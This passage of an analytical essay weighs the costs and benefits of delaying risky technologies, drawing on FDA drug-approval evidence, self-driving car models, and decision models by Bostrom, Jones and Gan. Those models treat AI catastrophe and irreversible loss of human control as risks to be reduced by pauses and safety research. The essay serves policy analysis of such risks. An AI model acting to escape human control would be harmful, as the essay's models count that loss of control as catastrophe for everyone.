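The gain in life-years depends on the dollar value assigned to each one. Philipson and colleagues give a range of $100,000 to $300,000, but their figures of 180,000 and 310,000 life-years match the lower value. At $300,000, the same dollar gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. The 2008 version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, lowered the bottom of the range for the dollar gain to $14 billion. At $300,000 per life-year, that is about 47,000 life-years, less than the upper bound on the loss.

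A single drug, Vioxx, casts more serious doubt on the result. Merck launched the arthritis treatment in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after research showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but most side effects never appear in such reports. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Graham and colleagues compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44 per cent of them fatal.

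That would mean about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues estimated that each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, so Vioxx alone would have caused the loss of between 630,000 and 1 million life-years, at least twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

The fees may have had nothing to do with Vioxx's approval, since the drug might have passed a slower review too. An FDA official also objected that Graham's estimate of the deaths came from a mathematical model and its assumptions. Still, if the estimate is even half right, 56,000 life-years was far too low to be an upper bound on the harm. Vioxx is an example of tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. The FDA could decide well about hundreds of drugs and lose all the benefit through one mistake.

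### Approvals just before a deadline

The review targets also changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that priority drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen roughly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the targets existed.

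Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter admitted mistakes but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). In the corrected figures, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others (Fierce Healthcare). That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result.

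The 2012 study used 337 drugs. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies that the true ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers under pressure rushed the wording of labels and consulted outside advisers less often.

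In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the data, added other factors that might explain the pattern, and repeated the analysis. The link was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had also taken part in the FDA's challenge to the 2008 study, so each side has defended its earlier position, and the safety effect of these deadlines remains unproven.

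Some support for it comes from approvals with no formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64 per cent of approvals, compared with an average of about 7.4 per cent for each of the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more serious side effects, including deaths, even compared with drugs approved in the same year for the same type of disease. Cohen and colleagues argue that the rushes most likely occur because officials want to finish pending work before these dates.

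By one estimate, rushed drug reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate does not count the patients helped by the same drugs, because their number could not be observed, so it is unclear whether the rush does more harm than good. But approving a drug in late December instead of January gets it to patients only a few weeks sooner, whereas a danger that reviewers miss can last for years.

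The rush is hard to reconcile with the blame argument, which implies that officials short of time will reject a drug or postpone the decision. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials approve instead because outsiders judge regulators by the number of new drugs, which is visible immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. The fee law gave the FDA a similar incentive, because the agency could lose money for staff if it missed its targets. Carpenter and colleagues describe this penalty as certain and quick compared with the damage from a poor decision. As a deadline approached, another week of review became much more harmful to the agency, though not to patients. A regulator may lean towards delay or approval, depending on which of its mistakes other people can see.

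### Approving first and checking later

The FDA can also approve a drug before the evidence is complete. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a stand-in measure, such as tumour size. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Patients get the drug years earlier, but they risk taking something that doesn't help them.

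That risk has been considerable for cancer drugs. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of such drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit to patients for 43 per cent of these uses, yet the FDA had given full approval to 63 per cent. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive the drug. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

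### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drug regulators can choose a false-approval rate because they can use controlled trials to estimate how often a useless drug would pass. AI developers can't run such trials for the harms that worry them most, because that would mean giving a dangerous model to criminals in some countries and withholding it from those in others. Developers rely instead on substitutes, such as attacks on simulated networks, and do not know how often a model that passes their tests would cause a disaster. They could borrow the formula from Montazerhodjat and Lo, but they would have to guess most of the numbers.

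The case for a laxer standard for drugs that treat deadly diseases also depends on who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries an unproven drug may be cured by it and also bears the risk of side effects. If an AI model can break into computer systems, its customers get the benefits, but the victims may be people who have never used it. The argument that severe illness justifies a laxer standard also applies to an AI system that recommends treatments to consenting patients, but it is much weaker for a general release that mainly endangers other people.

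An AI company can also switch off a model on its own servers much faster than drugs have typically been withdrawn. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 three days after release. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that eventually left the market somewhere. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first report of a harmful reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Faster withdrawal reduces the harm from a false approval if the harm builds up slowly and someone notices. It doesn't help against an attack that is over in an afternoon, or once other people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

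Drug companies sell drugs, but a separate agency decides whether to approve them. An AI developer usually both sells a system and decides whether to release it, and may bear little of the resulting harm, so evidence that the FDA is too cautious does not show that AI companies are. In both fields, though, the consequences that are easier to see have more influence on the decision. An AI developer sees lost sales within days and can trace them to its own decision, but has no record of the harms it prevented by waiting.

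The lesson of Vioxx applies at least as strongly to AI. A long run of releases without serious incident is weak evidence that a company's standard is right if most of the expected harm would come from a disaster that has not happened yet. The experience with accelerated approval also applies to a company that plans to release a model to a few customers and finish testing later. The company should start the remaining tests before the release and decide in advance which results would end the release, because a model is harder to withdraw once customers are paying for it.

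## What does the public lose while a useful but dangerous AI system waits?

Drugs treat known diseases, so economists can estimate how many patients a slow approval harms. For most AI systems, nobody can identify the people a delay would harm. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because they would replace human drivers, whose safety record is well known. In 2016, for example, more than 37,000 people died on American roads.

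### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated how many lives Americans would lose by waiting for better self-driving cars. They compared letting companies sell the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tried 500 sets of assumptions, such as how quickly the cars spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every case, and in the short run in most.

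RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios in detail.

| | Release when 10 per cent safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80 per cent of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, a 20-year delay results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of about 500 a week. Hardly any of those deaths would occur in the first years. If cars that were 10 per cent safer drove 1 per cent of all miles, they would prevent about 37 of the 37,000 deaths in a year. Once cars that are 90 per cent safer drive 80 per cent of the miles, they would prevent more than 26,000. A regulator who looked only at the first year of a delay would therefore underestimate how many deaths it would cause.

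Kalra and Groves assume that the cars learn from experience, so they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Delay therefore slows the improvement that the regulator is waiting for. But in these two scenarios, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Most of the extra deaths from delay probably occur because people keep driving themselves for another 20 years.

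The result also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers from the start, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to check this. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between the two policies. Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

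### What the cars' record shows

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller advantage for crashes in general, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

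These results are much closer to RAND's stricter standards than to the 10 per cent one. Waymo achieved them by running its own fleet in selected cities, a middle course between keeping the cars off the road and selling them to everyone. The evidence is limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026) and the worst crashes are rare.

Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes, or about three per million miles. If a delay kept the fleet from driving a million miles, there would be about three more of these crashes, provided that the passengers travelled in ordinary cars instead.

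This method works because most crashes are separate events that each hurt a few people. It can miss a tail risk like the one from Vioxx. Suppose a fleet saves 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that attackers take control of all the cars and kill 200,000 people. The expected loss is 2,000 lives a year, twice the number saved. Yet the fleet has an 82 per cent chance of going 20 years without such an attack.

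The main worries about frontier models are disasters of this kind, and developers can't learn from a series of them as carmakers learn from crashes. A model that helps people attack computer networks also doesn't necessarily replace something more dangerous, as a self-driving car replaces a worse driver.

### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

The largest estimates of what the public loses by waiting concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, asks whether launching it would lengthen or shorten the lives of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because 170,000 people already die every day.

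His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, which he rounds to 1,400. If p is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

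(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − p > 0.029, so p must be below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, the average person can expect 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 without a launch.

Bostrom also calculates the cut-off for a gain of only 20 years and for cases where life after the launch is better as well as longer. The last row of the table applies his formula to a gain of two years.

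| Years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 42 | 4.8% | 52.4% | 90.5% |

Even when the risk is below the 97 per cent cut-off, launching later may be better than launching now. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent now, but two years of work would halve it. Launching now would give people an average of 700 years of life, while waiting would give them about 1,000, even if one person in 20 died during the wait. Bostrom also models when to launch, and often finds that a short pause is best once the system exists.

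If a successful launch would prevent almost all deaths, each week of delay means about 1.2 million preventable deaths, or 0.015 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. A six-week delay means about 7 million, but would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points, or one chance in 1,100.

### Objections to the 97 per cent figure

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His formula therefore gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Critics add that the gamble is worse in one respect, because it could leave nobody alive, while the plan's survivors could have descendants.

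Bostrom has replied that he did not mean to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and leaves out much that matters. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a technology to develop, and notes that the massacre would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to judge the two cases differently. But if life expectancy is too crude a measure for judging the massacre, it is also too crude for deciding whether to take the gamble.

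Other critics doubt that people would gain close to 1,400 years. Superintelligence might not deliver such medicine, or might deliver it only to a few, and ordinary research might extend lives without it. Allowing for these doubts lowers the cut-off but leaves it high. If the survivors of a launch had only a one-in-ten chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise got 40, the cut-off would still be 77 per cent. If a launch was sure to bring the full benefit but ordinary medicine had a one-in-ten chance of matching it, the cut-off would be 87 per cent.

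How much people value distant years matters more. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once, although the average number of years is the same either way. People may also value distant years less. If they discount future years at 3 per cent a year, a remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (m + 0.03) years, where m is the annual death rate. Bostrom's death rates make that about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the cut-off for acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. This fits the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the best choice at that discount rate is never to launch if the risk is 50 per cent and safety work cannot reduce it.

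### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist, including their concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. The calculation leaves out any concern for people born later or for humanity's survival itself.

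Bostrom (2003) reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that humanity could eventually support about 10 billion people around each of 10 trillion stars. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Avoiding extinction would still matter more than speed, because extinction would lose all of the potential lives, while a delay would lose only those that would have come first.

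Suppose humanity could flourish in space for a billion years. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 million years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one chance in nine billion. If only existing people count, the required cut is several million times larger.

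The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper already noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people must still be alive to enjoy the benefits. But its case for long delays assumes that lives that never begin are a loss, and that distant lives matter nearly as much as present ones. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions. Even someone who accepts both should not favour every delay, because a pause that made extinction even slightly more likely would be a terrible mistake.

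### Who would have to agree?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing the calculation for existing people first and leaving future generations for later. Häggström accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that the world should hurry, while Bostrom can reply that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

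Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but he has found a real gap in Bostrom's argument. Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

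Consent matters even more because people would lose different amounts by waiting. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people do. A majority vote could therefore impose a fatal delay on some people or an unwanted risk on others.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's calculation is mainly about longer lives, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with higher incomes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year and that, in return, people accept a hazard rate of 1 per cent. The hazard rate here is the chance per year of human extinction, if it has not happened yet.

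A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 per cent gained from growth. But as people get richer, they would give up more consumption for an extra year of life. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

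How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk.

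With a hazard rate of 2 per cent, the risk costs 12 per cent of consumption from the start, so the best choice is not to use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones describes both hazard rates as "completely made up", and the results differ so much between them that such a calculation can settle little without a good estimate of the risk.

In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without a medical benefit that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

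| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 per cent risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a year of life. In the units of Jones's model, a person's future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with 10 per cent growth and 350 with infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate while raising growth to 10 per cent, that future is worth 458. Longer life adds more years to enjoy, so its value is not limited in the same way.

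Giving more weight to the future can justify either more or less caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the 7.1 per cent cut-off falls to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because the extra years of life count for more too. Like Bostrom's formula, the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that a lower cut-off might then be right.

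### From superintelligence to a single model

Both sets of results suggest that how much the public loses when an AI system is held back depends heavily on how many lives the system would save. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day would fairly measure the loss from a six-week hold only if the hold delayed the end of almost all disease and ageing by six weeks. The loss is likely to be far smaller for a model well short of superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that such systems would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients around the world.

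Suppose a new model would help chemists find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a six-week hold on the model makes the drug arrive six weeks late, about 1,150 people die who would otherwise have lived. If the chemists can spend half of that time on work they had to do anyway, the drug arrives three weeks late and about 580 people die. If an existing model can help them just as well, the hold causes no deaths.

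## What does waiting buy, and when does it stop paying?

Developers can use a hold to make a system safer and to find out how dangerous it is. It is easy to leave the benefit of finding out of the basic test, (p0 − p1) × L > c × t, by estimating p1 as if the company will release the system after the hold whatever it learns.

### Option value

Suppose a company is deciding whether to make a new model available for anyone to download. Once people have copies, the company can't take them back. Releasing the model now would bring benefits worth $1 billion, and waiting four weeks would reduce them to $800 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that would let criminals do $6 billion of damage. The company counts all the benefits and all the damage.

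Releasing now is worth $1 billion minus 10 per cent of $6 billion, or $400 million. If the company has no plan to change the model, p1 seems to equal p0, and the basic test favours immediate release. But suppose four weeks of testing would show for certain whether the flaw exists, and the company would cancel the release if it did. Waiting then gives a 90 per cent chance of $800 million and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, which is worth $720 million on average. That is $320 million more than releasing now, even though the model is no safer.

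Economists call this kind of gain option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions such as whether to clear a forest, as did separate work by Claude Henry the same year. An owner who leaves the forest standing can still clear it next year, but nobody can restore it to what it was once it has been cleared. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised similar reasoning about business investment in 1994, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examined how the two ideas were related.

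Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the two measures capture different things. The environmental measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the example, waiting is worth $200 million without the test and $720 million with it, so this measure is $520 million. The investment measure is the net gain from being able to wait at all, which is $320 million. Both lead to the same decision if the company uses them correctly, but only the investment measure gives the amount it gains by waiting.

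The gain from waiting depends on three conditions set out in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*: the outcome is uncertain, the step cannot be undone, and waiting brings new information.

| Version of the example | Release now | Wait four weeks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test always finds the flaw | $400 million | $720 million | Wait |
| Test finds the flaw half the time | $400 million | $460 million | Wait |
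| Test finds nothing | $400 million | $200 million | Release |
| Test always finds the flaw, but the company can also withdraw the model after $600 million of damage | $840 million | $720 million | Release |

With a test that gives no false alarms, the company should wait only if the test would catch the flaw at least 39 per cent of the time. The last row applies if the company runs the model on its own servers and a flawed model brings no benefit before the company switches it off. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay publishing a model for download than to delay offering it as an online service.

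Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a cure arrives. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse.

Few studies have estimated how large option value is in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up. Neither result is much of a guide to AI, where the value of waiting depends on how good the tests are.

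### Learning through use

Information about a technology's risks may arrive slowly, and a company or government can release the technology in stages. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), objects that people discover some harms only by using the technology. If so, withholding it from everyone also prevents the learning that the delay was meant to allow.

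A small trial can sometimes get round this problem. Suppose laboratory tests can't find the flaw in the example, but four weeks of real use would. The company could offer the model to 5 per cent of customers on its own servers and withhold the download. If a flawed model did 5 per cent of the full damage during the trial, the expected damage would be $30 million. The plan would be worth about $700 million, compared with $400 million for releasing the download immediately. But a trial with trusted customers reveals little about what criminals would do with the model, and it may miss problems that appear only when millions of people use it.

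### When to stop waiting

A developer that keeps making its system safer could always find a reason to wait a little longer. Damon Binder proposed a simple stopping rule in 2021, and Bostrom uses a close relative of it in his work on superintelligence. Keep waiting as long as:

r × p > m × (1 − p)

- p is the chance that a launch now would end in catastrophe.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces p, as a share of p per year.
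- m is the chance per year of losing the benefits because of the wait.

The left-hand side is the risk that another year of work removes. The right-hand side is the chance of missing a launch that would have gone well. In Binder's model, m is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. In Bostrom's model, m is the average person's chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent a year. Bostrom also subtracts a small amount from the right-hand side because people get to live through the year they spend waiting.

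If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, under Bostrom's version it is better to wait until the risk falls to about 19 per cent. This is far below his 97 per cent cut-off, which applied to a choice between launching now and never launching. The table shows the results of his formula for other rates of progress.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
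|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when progress in reducing the risk is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and very fast progress soon makes the system safe enough to launch. The wait also depends on what people value. For a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

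Binder's version usually allows much longer delays, because it counts only humanity's survival. If other dangers had a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, the same 10 per cent rate of progress would justify waiting until the risk from launching fell to 1.9 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that would take 31 years. Few people would dispute the stopping rule, but they can still disagree by decades about the right date, because they disagree about which losses to count and how fast safety work reduces the risk.

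### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to change once superintelligence exists. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at the original pace, and then a long period in which little improves.

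Suppose the risk is 30 per cent when the system is ready. If progress cut the risk at a rate of 90 per cent a year, it would fall to 9.5 per cent after six months. Another year at 50 per cent would bring it to 4.7 per cent. At that pace, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 3.4 per cent. But if progress then slowed to 10 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 19 per cent, so the developer should launch at once. The best pause in this example is therefore 18 months.

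Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before fully deploying it. In some of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the early stage to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

In another version, he adds option value. The system's initial risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown, but equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, while a failure raises it to 64 per cent. The developer therefore can't sensibly fix a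 launch date in advance. It needs a rule for which results would justify a launch, and must be willing to follow it when a test goes badly.

The case for a late pause depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Work might move to less careful developers, or computing power might build up during the pause and lead to a sudden leap when it ends. He thinks a leading developer can avoid many of these problems by using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

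### When the finished system is already dangerous

In Bostrom's pause models, a catastrophe from the new system can happen only when someone launches it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops this assumption. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate is:

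(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger per month of operating the current model, which Gan calls state hazard.
- k is the danger of each unit of progress towards a stronger model, which he calls step hazard.
- v is the speed of progress per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 halves the hazard.

Both h and k rise as models become more capable. A company that slows down operates each model for longer, so it accumulates more state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same because it still has to take every step. Slowing down therefore helps only if researchers use the extra time to add to S. Knowledge they gain early protects every later model.

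Gan shows how much this matters with a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power, down from 50 per cent, and raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent. The rule extends the 18 months to 30. With his central estimate of how productive safety research is, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 16 per cent. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises the chance of catastrophe to about 80 per cent.

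### What a month of pause is worth

To value a pause, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to 1.386. If the company pauses for a month and then resumes exactly where it left off, the cumulative hazard falls by about:

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of operating the current model during the pause. At the start, m is 0.086 and A is 1.386, so the new knowledge removes 0.119 (m times A) of the hazard. Because the current model is still fairly weak, w adds back only 0.002. The month's pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 per cent.

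At month 15.1, another month of pause would remove 0.090 of hazard through new knowledge but add 0.053 through exposure to a much more dangerous model. From month 15.9, the added hazard exceeds the reduction. Just before the end, operating the model carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, and little later hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

The result depends heavily on what the company does with the computing power that had gone into capability research.

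| Use of computing power during the pause | Hazard removed by a month at the start | Chance of catastrophe after a one-month pause | Pausing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0.057 | 74% | month 14.8 |
| Safety research continues at its usual pace | 0.117 | 72% | month 15.9 |
| Freed computing power goes to safety research | 0.255 | 68% | month 16.7 |

The first month of the pause adds more than four times as much safety in the last row as in the first row. Yet both pauses delay the stronger models by one month, so the public could not tell from a pause's length alone how much safety it had added.

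These figures are forecasters' judgements, not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also judged that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same cut. Citing his 0.117 as evidence that pauses work would therefore be circular. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give lower median risks, of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and a pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion, the first month lowers the risk only to about 9.2 per cent.

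Gan's scenario favours an early pause, while Bostrom favours a late one, mainly because they disagree about how well safety research on weak models protects stronger ones. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. In his main case, the best time to start is immediately, and this holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. But if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models improve, the best start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause, so starting too early adds little risk even in this case.

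Gan also considers a company that resumes with the extra computing power that became available during the pause, and so passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start would then lower the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieved nothing. This assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous, but Bostrom worries that a sudden leap after a pause would be more dangerous.

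### The price of a guaranteed limit

A government might want to guarantee that the hazard never exceeds a fixed ceiling and that development never falls too far behind schedule. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the three leading companies combined, which means about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month. Gan also limits the delay to any stage of development to 12 months, based on the lead over a rival.

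Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months in the schedule. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's central estimate, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the schedule.

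He then describes a plan that does keep them if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the estimate. The companies put all their computing power into safety research for the first year, then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so they need only 12.5 per cent of it to keep up the original pace of capability research, and the rest goes to safety. If productivity is exactly 69 per cent of the estimate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

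Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the services they would have received in the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13 per cent of the value of the services, because far more computing power and much better models are available in the later years. The 13 per cent figure assumes that getting from automated software engineering to superhuman AI takes 18 months at full speed. If it takes 36 months, the five-year loss rises to 43 per cent.

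Better evidence would reduce the loss that comes with the guarantee. If the government could be sure that productivity was no lower than Gan's central estimate, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, and the five-year loss would be 4.1 per cent. Studies that measure how much safety research reduces risk could therefore save customers more than the studies cost, but nobody has yet measured this.

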